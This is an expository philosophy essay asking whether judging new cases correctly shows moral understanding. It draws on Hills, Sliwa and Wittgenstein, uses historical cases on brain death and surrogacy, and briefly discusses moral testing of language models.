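# Applying moral principles to new situations as a test of moral understanding

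## What is the test, and why would a new case reveal understanding?

A person can repeat a moral rule correctly for years without seeing why it is wrong to break it. Philosophers use the term "moral understanding" for a grasp of why an act is right or wrong, beyond the knowledge that it is. One proposed test is to give someone a new case that nobody has taught them to judge and that they cannot settle by its superficial resemblance to cases they know. If they judge it correctly and for the right reason, that seems to show that they already understood the rule. Researchers now also give new cases to language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text), because the models may have been trained on the old ones.

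Suppose a teacher gives two learners, Martin and Ruth, the rule "do not read other people's letters" and the same examples: a sealed envelope on the doormat, a letter that a brother has left open on his desk, and a bundle of love letters in a drawer. Martin memorizes the rule and its examples, while Ruth understands that the rule lets people decide who knows what they write to one another. As long as the cases involve letters, nobody could tell the two apart, because both leave the letters alone and say it is wrong to read other people's letters. Years later, each finds a flatmate's unlocked phone on the kitchen table with a conversation open on the screen. Nobody has ever said anything to them about phones. Ruth leaves it alone and can explain that the messages were for the flatmate, who has not offered to share them. Because the phone isn't a letter, Martin doesn't think the rule applies,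 and he may well read the messages.

"Do not read other people's letters" is a moral principle, a general claim that a kind of act is right or wrong, or that there is a reason for or against it. Ruth's judgement that it would be wrong to read these messages is a verdict. The morally relevant features of the case are the facts that bear on that verdict, such as that the flatmate has not agreed to anyone else reading the conversation. Other facts, such as that the words appear on a screen and not on paper, are surface features. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, gives an example in its report on work by the philosopher Joshua May and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere: whether a lie is part of a surprise party can matter to the verdict on it, but whether someone tells it on a Monday does not. Ruth's case is less clear-cut because an unlocked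 phone can look like an invitation, and part of what she sees is that leaving it unlocked through carelessness does not amount to consent.

Martin has a memorised answer, meaning a verdict or explanation that he reproduces from earlier examples, or from surface likeness to them, without grasping the reason for it. This worked well for letters. He does not have to be cynical or unintelligent to rely on it. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, quotes Karen Jones's case of Peter, who is sincerely committed to opposing sexism and racism and recognises the glaring instances. He could sometimes see that subtler cases were sexist or racist once somebody had explained why, but he was bad at working this out for himself in new cases. So someone can have good will, a correct principle and some ability to follow an explanation, and still be unable to apply the principle to new cases without help.

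The idea that people can recite what they don't understand goes back at least to Aristotle. In *Aristotle’s Nicomachean Ethics Book 7*, chapter 3, he holds that to repeat "the words of knowledge is no proof" of having it. People in the grip of anger or desire can recite proofs and the verses of the philosopher-poet Empedocles, and he compares them to actors and to learners who string words together before they understand them. He says the meaning has to become ingrained, which takes time. (The Greek, which the website Sententiae Antiquae prints in *Aristotle, Nicomachean Ethics 7.7-9* (2019), uses a verb for growing together.) The chapter is about weakness of will, or how people can act against what they know, and he mentions the learners only as a comparison. He does not propose new cases as a better test of knowledge.

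Aristotle gives a closer hint in the same chapter. He observes that someone may know that dry things are good for people and that things of a certain kind are dry, yet not know, or not have in mind, that the thing in front of him is of that kind. Martin's trouble in the kitchen is similar, except that he knows what is on the screen but not what kind of thing it would have to be for the rule to matter. More facts about the phone would not help him.

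### The argument in four premises

Why should the kitchen reveal something that recital does not? Set out in full, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Memorised answers reach only as far as the cases someone has learned and the look-alikes of those cases.
2. This case lies beyond both.
3. The learner gives the right verdict on it, and for the right reason.
4. A grasp of the reason explains that success better than any rival explanation does.

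Therefore the learner probably grasps the reason. This is an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor's diagnosis of measles from a rash. It is not a proof, because all four premises could be true of someone who does not understand.

After a learner passes the test, the odds that he understands are the earlier odds multiplied by the chance that someone who understands would pass, divided by the chance that someone who doesn't would pass. If the examiner asks only for a yes or a no, a guesser is right half the time, so a single correct verdict can at best double the odds. Ten correct verdicts in a row are much stronger evidence, since a guesser manages that about once in a thousand attempts. But guessing is easier to rule out than a blanket rule. A learner who answers "wrong" to every question about someone else's belongings would get full marks on ten forbidden acts, or on a hundred.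 Only a case where the act is permitted would expose his mistake, such as reading a flatmate's message after the flatmate calls from the shower, "read me what my sister says."

Each premise can fail in its own way. Premise 1, that memorised answers stop at look-alikes, depends on what counts as a look-alike. A phone and a letter look very different, but both carry written words from one person to another, so a learner who has memorised "written words, not for me, leave alone" can pass the kitchen case with no idea why the rule holds. Somebody therefore has to fix a measure of likeness before the test. If an examiner decides whether the phone was a look-alike only after seeing the result, premise 1 will be true whatever happens and can't support the argument.

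People also memorise reasons. If the teacher had added "because letters are private", Martin could have memorised that too. Since everyone around him calls messages private, he could then give both the verdict and the explanation for the phone case. A memorised reason applies to more new cases than a memorised example does. Hills distinguishes knowing why an act is wrong from understanding why, because someone can know why and still be unable to explain or judge a similar case. That distinction may well be right, but an examiner can't use it to determine whether Martin's answer about the phone came from knowing why or understanding why.

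Premise 2 is hard to verify because whether a case is new, in any sense, depends on what the learner has met before, and we can't learn that by inspecting the case itself. If Ruth's mother once told her off for picking up a phone, Ruth's verdict in the kitchen may be as memorised as Martin's verdicts on letters, and she may not remember the occasion. The problem is especially serious for language models because, as UAB Reporter puts it, they have in effect memorised the internet, including the published test questions and the commentary on them.

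Premise 3 covers both the verdict and the reason for it. The part about the verdict assumes that there is a right answer and that the examiner knows it. Most people will agree about the flatmate, but fewer will agree about a parent looking at a twelve-year-old's phone, and in that case a "mistake" may only show that the learner and the examiner disagree. The part about the reason is harder to check because the examiner can't see the reason in the act. Hills recalls Kant's two shopkeepers, who both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and she adds a third who gives it because somebody told him it was right. Similarly, in the kitchen, one person leaves the phone alone because the messages are not hers to read, and another because the flatmate might come back. The examiner can ask, but the learner may answer with a respectable reason found after reaching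 the verdict in some other way.

The rivals in premise 4 include luck and blanket caution, which have already come up. A learner may also have a different rule that happens to cover the case. For example, "do not touch other people's things" forbids picking up the phone, whatever is on the screen. The question can also give the answer away. An examiner who asks "would it be all right to read her private messages without her permission?" has already picked out the relevant features, so the learner only has to recognise the tone. Kilov and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters* (2025), raise this complaint against moral tests for language models. The wording of the usual test stories marks out the morally relevant features beforehand, which may inflate the scores, so they wrote new scenarios in which the model has to find those features among irrelevant details. A neutral version of the kitchen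 case would mention only the phone, the kettle, the hour and the conversation on the screen.

A rival explanation defeats premise 4 only if it makes the pass about as likely as a grasp of the reason would, and was not far-fetched to begin with. Such an explanation is easier to find for some learners than for others. Few people have a stock reply ready for every new case, but a language model may have read replies to a great many situations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes what Haas and colleagues (2026) call the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable underlying commitments.

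Success in a new case supports the conclusion that someone understands the principle, but failure does not show that they don't. Someone from a place without phones might mistake the screen for a kind of noticeboard and read the messages, even though she understands why she shouldn't read other people's letters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts this in terms of Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A single pass or failure does not prove whether the capacity is present. For instance, a language model that cannot reply in a test's format may still show the capacity in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

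### Evidence of understanding, or part of it?

People who say that someone who understands a rule can apply it to new cases may mean that passing such a test is evidence of understanding, or that being able to pass is part of what understanding is. The two claims are often conflated, but they have different consequences.

In the *Blue Book*, Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguishes criteria from symptoms. Suppose medicine defines angina, here a disease of the throat, as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. Finding the bacillus is then the criterion of angina, while an inflamed throat is a symptom, because doctors have learned from experience that it goes with the bacillus. "Whoever has the bacillus has angina" restates the definition, but "whoever has an inflamed throat has angina" is a hypothesis that could turn out false. If passing the test is evidence of understanding, Ruth's success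 with the phone is like the inflamed throat. If the ability to apply principles to new cases is part of understanding, that ability belongs to the definition.

Hills makes the stronger claim that moral understanding "essentially involves a set of abilities", and she lists six. Two of them concern cases similar but not identical to the one at hand. A person who has them can draw the right conclusion about the similar case from the reason that applies there, and can supply that reason when given the conclusion. Paulina Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that this conception is too narrow and that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. Dishaw's *The Object of Moral Understanding* (2024) argues that what a person grasps may be how a consideration supports an action, which is not the same as an explanation of why the action is right. How much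 of the phone test belongs to the definition of moral understanding therefore depends on which definition one uses. Even Hills's abilities match the test only loosely, because her learner draws the conclusion from a reason she already has, while Ruth had to pick out the reason from many other facts in the kitchen.

Even if the stronger claim is true, a pass does not prove understanding. An examiner still has to infer a lasting ability from a single performance, and Hills's other four abilities remain unchecked. The two claims differ over someone who really cannot extend the letter rule to anything. If the ability is part of understanding, he does not fully understand the rule, however well he talks about it. If passing is only evidence, he may still fully understand it. The strength of that evidence also depends on whether a child, an adult or a machine takes the test, because the rival explanations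 for a pass differ, while the definition of understanding stays the same for all three.

The weaker claim, that passing the test is evidence of understanding, also has a difficulty. Doctors could learn that inflamed throats are correlated with the bacillus because they could look for the bacillus separately. To learn in the same way that passing is correlated with understanding, an examiner would need an independent way to tell who understands. The obvious candidates, such as asking for an explanation in the learner's own words, are open to the same doubt about memorised answers. Without an observed correlation, anyone who treats the test as evidence while staying neutral on what understanding consists in has to rely on the comparison of explanations in premise 4.

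Wittgenstein doubted that people can usually say which phenomenon is the criterion and which the symptom. He remarked that doctors use the names of diseases without ever deciding, and that this need not be a deplorable lack of clarity. An examiner can probably manage in most cases without deciding whether passing the test is a criterion of understanding or a symptom of it. The choice matters when a learner who passes every time is found to have a booklet containing all the cases and answers. If passing is only evidence of understanding, the discovery of the booklet undermines that evidence. If the ability being tested is part of understanding, the learner still hasn't shown it on Hills's account, because the ability she lists is to draw the conclusion from the reason, and this learner draws it from the booklet.

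## What makes a moral situation new?

Phones were new to Martin and Ruth, but the morally important features of the flatmate's messages were the same as those of any letter. Other situations would trouble Ruth too. In the 1950s doctors began to see patients whose hearts were beating but whose brains had stopped working, and everything she knows about why killing is wrong might not tell her whether such a patient was still alive. A case can look new but have familiar features, combine familiar features in a new way, separate features that had always occurred together, or raise a question that the existing concept doesn't answer. Some of these are much harder than others for someone who has only memorised answers.

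### New surfaces and new combinations

An email has no paper, stamp or envelope, but reading someone else's email is wrong for the same reason as reading their letter. The sender chooses who will read it, and a stranger who reads it overrides that choice. The philosopher James Moor gives a plainer example in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985). If a burglar steals office equipment that happens to include computers, the computers raise no new moral question. Moor also describes a bank programmer who took the fractions of a cent left over when the bank rounded off interest and paid them into his own account. Moor calls this ordinary stealing, although someone who had learned that theft means taking what the owner will miss might not recognise it as theft.

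Success on a case that is new only on the surface is the weakest evidence of understanding, because its likeness to old cases may be enough to produce the right verdict. An email, for instance, looks much like a letter. An examiner can make the surface stranger, such as by asking about a record of where the flatmate's phone has been, but this may also change morally relevant facts. Even switching from a letter to an ordinary email can do so. If the email is in a work account whose owner has agreed that the employer may inspect it, that agreement bears on the verdict.

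A situation can be new because it combines features that everyone has met separately. *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), a Supreme Court of California ruling on surrogacy, mentions a defendant who had entered a home to sell securities fraudulently. An appeal court upheld his conviction for burglary. The legislators had probably never pictured such a burglar, but the wording of their statute covered him. It is less obvious that the moral objection to burglary covers him. If the objection is that intruders make people unsafe in their own homes, it does not apply to a salesman whom the householder invites in, although his fraud is still wrong.

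Nobody can memorise a verdict for every combination of features. Ten features that may each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. But a learner could memorise how much each feature counts for or against an act, then add up the weights. This works until one feature changes how another counts. A promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but if a robber extracted it at knifepoint, it may be no reason at all. A learner who adds up weights would still count the promise as a reason. A new combination is therefore a good test when its features interact in this way. Otherwise, it is not a much better test than a case with new surface details.

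### Heartbeat and brain function

Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors could declare people dead without deciding whether death was the end of the heartbeat or of brain function. Clinton (2025) explains in *Defining Death Anew* that the two depended on each other. The brain dies without blood from the heart and lungs, and the heart and lungs stop without stimulation from the brain. A doctor who declared a patient dead because his heart had stopped would therefore have reached the same verdict whether the heartbeat or brain function was what mattered.

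Ventilators changed this by supplying air to patients whose brains no longer made them breathe, so their hearts could keep beating. *History of brain death as death* (De Georgia, 2014) dates the first mass-produced ventilator to 1955. In 1954, the neurologist Robert Schwab examined a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital who was on a respirator after a massive brain haemorrhage. The patient had no reflexes, did not breathe unaided and showed no electrical activity in the brain, but the heart was still pumping blood. Schwab and his colleagues concluded that the patient was dead and turned the respirator off. In 1959, the French doctors Mollaret and Goulon described similar patients but were less sure they were dead. They named the condition *coma dépassé*, "beyond coma", and treated it as a sign that death would follow, not as death itself. The two groups agreed on the medical facts but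 disagreed about whether to call them death.

American courts still used breath and heartbeat to decide whether someone was dead. In April 1957 Hugh and Lucy Smith were in a car accident in Arkansas. Hugh died at the scene, and Lucy lay unconscious in hospital for 17 days before she died. Someone with an interest in the order of the deaths argued that both had died in the accident, because both lost the power to will at that instant. The Supreme Court of Arkansas dismissed the argument in 1958, reasoning that a person who is breathing, though unconscious, is not dead.

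Ten years later a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed a different standard. *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (Beecher, Adams, Barger and colleagues, 1968) set out how to recognise a brain that had permanently stopped working. The patient does not respond even to intense pain, does not move, and does not breathe during three minutes with the respirator off. The patient also has no reflexes, and the pupils are fixed and wide. A flat electroencephalogram, the recording of the brain's electrical activity, confirms the diagnosis. Doctors were to rule out very low body temperature and sedative drugs, and to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later.

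The committee gave two reasons for wanting a new definition. Patients in this state burdened their families, hospitals and other people who needed the beds, and obsolete criteria could cause controversy when surgeons sought organs for transplantation. These are reasons to settle the question, but they don't show that the patients are dead. The committee came closer to an argument when it observed that "no heart beat" had once been accurate enough because the brain died within minutes of the heart stopping. In Wittgenstein's terms, this treats the stopped heart as a symptom of death and the dead brain as closer to the criterion. But the committee also said that people used to regard the heart as the body's central organ. If so, the old standard was itself a criterion, and medicine was now replacing it.

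The committee's members disagreed about which they were doing. De Georgia recounts that Schwab urged Beecher not to try to redefine death, while the transplant surgeon Joseph Murray crossed out "irreversible coma" in his copy of the draft and wrote "death". The published report kept "irreversible coma" in its title and put "brain death" in the subtitle. The Harvard ethicist Robert Truog told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that the step from one to the other is not entirely intuitive. The committee still took that step when it advised doctors to declare the patient dead before turning off the respirator. Under the law at the time, doctors who reversed the order would be turning it off on a living person.

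Once the features no longer always occurred together, people had to say which one they had cared about. Clinton reports that the philosopher Robert Veatch chose consciousness, so he counted someone who had permanently lost it as dead even if the body still breathed by itself. Another philosopher, Richard Roelofs, objected that nobody doubts a frog survives the loss of its brain tissue, and found it hard to see why humans should be different. The neonatologist Paul Byrne and his colleagues accepted only the complete destruction of the brain as death, because they thought a brain that had merely stopped working might start again. The American model law of 1980 accepts the irreversible end of either breathing and circulation or all functions of the entire brain. British doctors had settled in 1976 on the brainstem, which controls breathing and makes consciousness possible. De Georgia points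 out that a patient with some remaining electrical activity in the cortex could therefore be dead in Britain and alive in the United States. A commission began to revise the American model law in 2020 and gave up in 2023 without agreement.

A new situation can expose a memorised answer by separating two features that had always occurred together. Before the ventilator, a patient's heart and brain stopped working at nearly the same time, so no patient could have revealed which one a medical student was relying on when they said "dead". On a ventilator, a patient's heart can keep beating after the brain has died, so the student's answer shows which one they rely on. It doesn't show whether they understand why that feature matters, because they may only have memorised "it's the brain that counts".

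### Genetic and gestational motherhood

An old legal maxim held that gestation demonstrates the mother. In *Johnson v. Calvert*, the Supreme Court of California quoted a scholar's remark that the maxim is ambiguous. Carrying a child might be what makes a woman its mother, or it might only prove that the child is genetically hers. Nobody had to choose between these readings as long as every woman who gave birth had also supplied the egg.

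Early surrogacy did not force the choice either. In the Baby M case, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 1988, Marybeth Whitehead had conceived by artificial insemination with the intending father's sperm. The contract she had signed was unfamiliar, but she was both the genetic and the birth mother, as mothers usually are. Laboratory fertilisation made it possible for one woman to carry an embryo formed from another woman's egg. *Personhood and Moral Status of The Embryo* dates the first such surrogacy in the United States to 1985.

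Crispina Calvert had lost her womb to surgery but still produced eggs. In January 1990, she and her husband Mark signed a contract with Anna Johnson, who agreed to carry an embryo formed from their egg and sperm and to give up all parental rights in return for $10,000. The two sides fell out during the pregnancy, and both went to court. California law allowed only one natural mother, but when the child was born that September, each woman had evidence that the law accepted as proof of motherhood. Johnson had given birth. Blood tests ruled her out as the genetic mother, and both sides agreed that Calvert was.

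Three courts found for the Calverts, but not all for the same reason, a difference that an examiner who marked only the verdicts would miss. The trial judge relied on genetics and, as the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported, acknowledged that his ruling clashed with a statute under which whoever gives birth is the mother. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Appellate Court Rules Against O.C. Surrogate*, the appeal court thought the statutes were clear and that the blood test decided the matter. The state's Supreme Court found that birth and genes were equally good proof of motherhood. Since they "do not coincide in one woman", it asked which woman had intended to bring about the birth of a child to raise as her own.

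Justice Joyce Kennard, who dissented alone, attacked the majority's reasoning. The majority had argued that the child would not exist without what the Calverts intended and did. Kennard replied that the child would not exist without Johnson either. The majority had also quoted the idea that the people who first conceive of a child deserve credit as its conceivers. Kennard answered that people justify rights in songs and inventions this way, but nobody can own a child. She would have decided the case by the child's best interests.

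British law has the opposite rule. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, the woman who carries the child "and no other woman" is the mother, unless, as the official commentary adds, someone later adopts the child or a court transfers parenthood. The two women are also not quite as separate as they appear under either law. *Motherhood, the "blank slate," and the language of surrogacy* points out that newborns recognise the smell of the woman who carried them, and that cells pass in both directions between her and the foetus.

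### Where the concept gives no answer

With death and motherhood, people could argue that one of the old marks had always been the one that counted. In other cases, they have no such mark to point to. In a 1945 paper called "Verifiability", the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined a creature that looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Our use of the word "cat" has never had to settle whether such a creature is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Waismann called this feature of concepts "open texture". As Margalit summarises the reasoning in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can fix how a term applies in all possible situations, because we cannot envisage them all.

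Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, since we regularly meet people who are neither clearly tall nor clearly not. "Cat" causes hardly any trouble until we imagine a cat that grows to a gigantic size. We could add a rule about size, but it would not help with a cat that came back from the dead. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart also wrote about the open texture of legal rules, as Zeifert discusses in *Rethinking Hart*. Ben-Yami (2025) objects that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. This difference matters for moral cases too, because a principle may give no answer to a case, or it may give one that nobody has worked out.

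Moor found gaps of this sort in the ethics of computing. He used the term "policy vacuum" for a situation in which a new technology lets people do something and either no policy covers it or the existing ones seem inadequate. Often one cannot derive a policy just by applying a moral theory, because there is also a "conceptual vacuum". Suppose that in 1985 Ruth copies a program from a friend's disk. It is unclear whether this is stealing, since the friend and the company that wrote the program both still have it. Moor asks whether a program is property at all or more like an idea that nobody owns. If it is property, it might be an expression, which copyright traditionally protects, or a process, which patents protect. It is also unclear whether the machine-readable version of a program is a copy of the human-readable version. The answer partly determines the facts, since it determines when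 two programs count as the same one and so whether Ruth has copied anything. Even once the concept is settled, someone still has to say why such property deserves protection.

A case like this has no established verdict for the learner to reproduce or the examiner to mark against. The examiner can look at whether the learner notices that there isn't one. Martin might answer at once that a program isn't a thing, so nobody can steal it, while Ruth might ask what the programmer loses when people copy the program. But a learner could easily memorise the reply "this raises difficult questions" too.

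A separation can also leave a gap, and people may disagree about whether it has. The Arkansas judges thought the ordinary concept of death easily settled Lucy Smith's case. Someone who agrees with Waismann might say that nobody had used the word with such patients in mind, and that the judges were extending the concept while believing they were only applying it.

### New acts and new beings

Philosophers also use "extending morality" to mean widening the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count. Someone who already thinks it wrong to hurt a dog for fun may come to think the same about an octopus. In the extensions described so far, the beings already count, and the question is whether a new act, harm or relation falls under the principle. Everyone in *Johnson v. Calvert* agreed that both women and the child mattered, but they disagreed about which relation made a woman the mother.

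A single case can require both steps. Suppose a survey ship is so loud that whales can no longer hear the calls they use to find one another. Someone whose rule is "do not wound people" has to recognize that whales can be wronged too, and that drowning out their calls is a harm even though it leaves no wound. If that person sees nothing wrong with the noise, an examiner can't tell from the verdict alone which step is missing.

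Brain death blurs the line between questions about an act and questions about who counts. In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage in a fall about a day before. His family had not consented, and they sued for wrongful death. As Clinton relates, the doctors won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was already dead when they operated. Whether removing his heart was an act of killing sounds like a question about the act, while whether there was still anyone there to kill sounds like a question about who counts. The two questions have to be answered together, since death changes what others owe to a person. But some obligations remain after death, and the complaint that nobody asked the family is just as serious if Tucker was already dead.

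### New to the learner or new to everyone

A test case needs to be new only to the person taking the test. Suppose a child has learned that your mother is the woman who gave birth to you and looks after you, and then meets a classmate whose parents adopted her. An examiner asks the child who should sit up with the classmate when she is ill. Adoption separates birth from upbringing, just as laboratory fertilisation separates birth from genes, and the child has never had to think about it. Adults have, and they will agree that the adoptive parents should. The examiner can therefore mark the child against an agreed answer that the child could not have memorised.

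When a case is new to everyone, students can't have memorised the answer, but there is also no agreed answer to mark them against. The Los Angeles Times (1993) described *Johnson v. Calvert* as the first case in the United States to choose between the woman who provides the egg, here Calvert, and the woman who gives birth, here Johnson. The British Parliament had chosen the woman who gives birth in 1990, so an examiner that year who failed a student for choosing Johnson would have had to reject Parliament's answer too. An examiner can still criticise the reasons given for an answer, as Justice Kennard did when she showed that the majority's argument about causes applied equally to both women. One can accept her objection and still think that Calvert was the mother.

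A case that was once new to everyone also stops being new. Anyone can now read the ruling, and a law student who answers "intention" may have understood the court's reason or only remembered the result. A language model has probably been trained on the ruling too. But an examiner can make a new case by changing the old one. Suppose a woman donates an egg to another woman, who carries the child and means to raise it. A student who remembers only that the genetic mother won will name the donor as the mother, while one who understands the court's reason will name the woman who gives birth, because she intended to raise the child. That second answer would show that the student understands why the court ruled as it did, though not that the court was right.

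## What is it to understand why something is wrong?

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently become troubled by it. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a friend she knows to be sensible and honest. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Learning a moral verdict from someone else's word is called moral testimony. Many philosophers find something odd about Eleanor's case, though they would see nothing odd in her asking the same friend when the last train leaves. The puzzle is what Eleanor lacks if her friend is right and Eleanor has good reason to trust her.

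Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, compares two claims about the same tax. If an expert says that adding one per cent to sales tax will raise a certain amount, we may check her credentials and then believe her. If she says that the increase would be morally wrong, many of us want to hear why before we agree. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, makes the same contrast with two apps. He thinks it perfectly reasonable to rely on Google Maps to get around New York, but he would not want to get his moral beliefs from Google Morals, an imaginary app that answers any moral question.

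The worry about relying on moral advisers cannot be only that they are unreliable or might deceive us. Advisers do disagree with one another and often have something to gain, but Howell points out that the app still seems a poor way to form moral beliefs even if we know it is reliable. The worry also remains when deception is unlikely. A man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should believe it. If he discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems strange for him to adopt the belief for that reason, even though his former self had no reason to lie to him.

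A better explanation is that Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why. Howell describes someone who asks the app whether it is wrong to cause pain to animals that cannot reason, and is told that it is. If she is then asked about animals with no conception of themselves, she may not see that the two questions are connected. She has the same trouble as Martin, who knew what to do about letters but didn't know what to do when he saw the phone.

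### Hills's six abilities

Hills says that understanding why an act is wrong means grasping the reason, and that this grasp consists of abilities. For example, suppose Ruth's brother has left a letter open on his desk. The verdict is that Ruth should not read it, and the reason is that the sender wrote it for him and nobody has agreed to let her see it. If Ruth understands this, she can do six things in the right circumstances.

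1. She can follow someone else's explanation. When her mother says that the sender was writing to her brother and to nobody else, Ruth sees how that counts against reading the letter.
2. She can explain it in her own words. She might tell a younger cousin, "She'd have written it differently if she'd known you would see it."
3. She can draw the conclusion from the reason. Told only who the letter is for and that nobody has offered to share it, she concludes that she should leave it alone.
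4. She can draw the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case. Told that the messages on a phone are for her flatmate, who has not offered to share them, she concludes that she should not read those either.
5. She can supply the reason when someone gives her the verdict. Told that it is wrong to read the letter, she can say why.
6. She can supply the reason in a similar but not identical case. Told that it would be wrong to read the messages, she can say why, without anyone having explained it to her.

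Martin could fake several of these abilities with a memorised reason such as "because letters are private". He may also appear to follow when someone explains the rule to him. The fourth and sixth abilities are harder to fake because they involve cases for which he has no memorised reason. Hills thinks that each of the six is necessary, so handling similar new cases is part of understanding. She suspects that together they are enough, provided that the verdict is true and the reason is the real one.

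Hills requires the abilities only "to at least some extent", and the new case has to be similar to the old one, though she does not say how similar. Ruth can therefore not know whether copying a computer program is theft and still understand why she should not take her neighbour's bicycle. Hills also holds that people can be wrong about whether they understand something, so an examiner learns little by asking Martin whether he does.

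### Knowing more

In another version of the case, Eleanor's friend Mary, who has thought a great deal about vegetarianism, tells her that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel to animals. Eleanor now knows why it is wrong, but Hills denies that she understands why, because she still can't say whether it is wrong to eat fish, or animals kept in better conditions.

Paulina Sliwa thinks that Mary understands more than Eleanor simply because she knows more. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she measures how much people know by the possibilities they can tell apart and rule out. Mary knows that farmers may crowd animals into filthy stalls, feed them badly or take away their young, and she knows which of these happen, while Eleanor knows only that something of the kind does. Similarly, Martin may know that letters are private without knowing whether this is because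 the paper belongs to the addressee or because the sender chose who would read it. Both explanations fit every letter he has come across, but they differ about messages on a screen, since glancing at one would do no harm if only the paper mattered.

If understanding is only more knowledge, a teacher could seemingly supply it one sentence at a time. Sliwa quotes the philosopher Stephen Grimm's objection that a student can accept every step of a mathematical proof on a teacher's word and still not see how the theorem follows. Sliwa replies that someone can accept a sentence without yet knowing what it says. Suppose Sara has never come across the idea of ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, and someone she trusts tells her that a remark was ableist. She learns that something was wrong with the remark, but hardly what. Martin may likewise have memorised the true sentence "letters are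 private" while knowing little of the truth it expresses.

Hills and Sliwa would both expect Martin to fail over the phone, so his failure doesn't support one view over the other. They disagree about the remedy. Sliwa thinks Eleanor could come to understand through many conversations with Mary over several weeks. Hills thinks trusting what others say usually won't produce a grasp of the reasons, and that Eleanor has to develop the abilities themselves. In practice the two remedies may differ little, since someone who talks to Mary for weeks will probably try out a few cases of her own.

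Hills and Sliwa also disagree about whether someone can understand why something is wrong without knowing why. Hills imagines a reader who happens to own the one accurate copy in a batch of bad history textbooks. He reads that Stalin was responsible for the deaths of millions and concludes that Stalin was evil. Hills says that he understands why Stalin was evil but does not know why, because he was lucky with the book. Sliwa answers that it sounds contradictory to say "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why". She thinks the reader has shown a general ability to understand such things, which we mistake for understanding why Stalin was evil.

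### What first-hand experience adds

Sliwa's main objection is that Hills describes the capacity too narrowly. All six abilities concern giving explanations, following them and drawing conclusions, but people also come to understand things through experience. She quotes George Orwell's account of walking behind a condemned man to the gallows in Burma. When the man stepped aside to avoid a puddle, Orwell wrote, he realised for the first time what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man. He did not reach this realisation through argument, and he could presumably have followed an argument against hanging the day before.

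Experience can also help people recognise the next case. A woman who has worked in a hostile office may notice harassment that her colleagues miss, and give it the weight it deserves, even if she can't explain what is wrong with it any better than they can. Sometimes nobody can explain a wrong yet. Sliwa mentions that before the word "stalking" came into common use in the early 1990s, victims could know quite well how someone was wronging them and still be unable to convey it to others.

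Sliwa therefore identifies moral understanding with the ability to acquire moral knowledge, which she compares to perfect pitch. People with perfect pitch can tell which note they are hearing, and people with moral understanding can tell right from wrong when they have the relevant evidence. They may do it by perception, imagination, emotion or reasoning, and someone weak in one of these can partly make up for it with another. Sliwa accepts that some new and complicated questions, such as how many refugees a community should accept, may require careful reasoning.

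On Sliwa's account too, understanding includes judging new cases, since an ability to tell right from wrong that worked only on familiar cases would be a poor one. But it doesn't include explaining the verdict. Sliwa also differs in counting the ability to learn from good advisers as part of understanding. If Ruth were unsure about the phone and called a wise aunt, Sliwa could give her some credit for choosing the aunt and taking in what she said. A test that forbids such calls therefore leaves out part of what Sliwa means by understanding.

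### Good judges who can't explain, and good explainers who misjudge

Sliwa's example of a good judge is Julie, who is honest and kind and does the right thing in every situation because she responds to the morally relevant features. When someone asks her to explain, she shrugs and says it was just the right thing to do, or that it would have been unkind not to help. Howell has a similar character, Unsophisticated Ursula, who acts and feels as she should but leaves the reasons to people with more training. Both characters are fictional, but psychologists have also found people who hold firmly to verdicts they can't justify.

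Sliwa thinks that Julie has deep moral understanding. Howell thinks that Ursula lacks understanding in Hills's sense, because she is poor at following and giving explanations, but he admires her anyway. Hills's account is less demanding than this suggests, since it requires the abilities only to some extent. "It would have been unkind not to help" is a short explanation, but it names a reason. If Julie can give a reason like this in a case that is new to her, she has a little of Hills's sixth ability.

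Julie can even be a good adviser. Sliwa imagines someone who dreads a quarrelsome relative at a family reunion and goes to her for help. Julie asks who else will be there and how the quarrels usually go, rather than saying what to do, until her visitor notices a way to avoid the fight without upsetting the rest of the family. An examiner who marked only explanations would miss this ability. Julie knows right from wrong when she sees it, but Sliwa adds that she may not be very good at abstract scenarios. An examiner who marked only verdicts might therefore miss it too if the cases were on paper, since a paragraph about a phone on a kitchen table shows her little of the situation.

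People who explain well but judge badly go wrong at different points. Howell's Alastair is a trained ethicist who can defend his opinions against anybody, but a subtle mistake in his theory leads him to a false verdict. On Hills's account, he does not understand the case, because nobody can understand why an act is wrong if it isn't wrong. Sliwa would agree, since Alastair doesn't know the right answer.

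Sliwa mentions other philosophers who reason very well about fairness and equality but don't notice when women around them are treated unfairly. These philosophers are harder for Hills to exclude. Suppose a lecturer on privacy reads the messages on her flatmate's phone and sees nothing wrong with it. Given the same facts in an exam question, she would have reached the right verdict and explained it well. Hills's third and fourth abilities apply only once someone has the reason, so the lecturer may have all six abilities even though she failed to notice that the reason applied. Sliwa would say that her moral understanding is very limited, at least in her own household.

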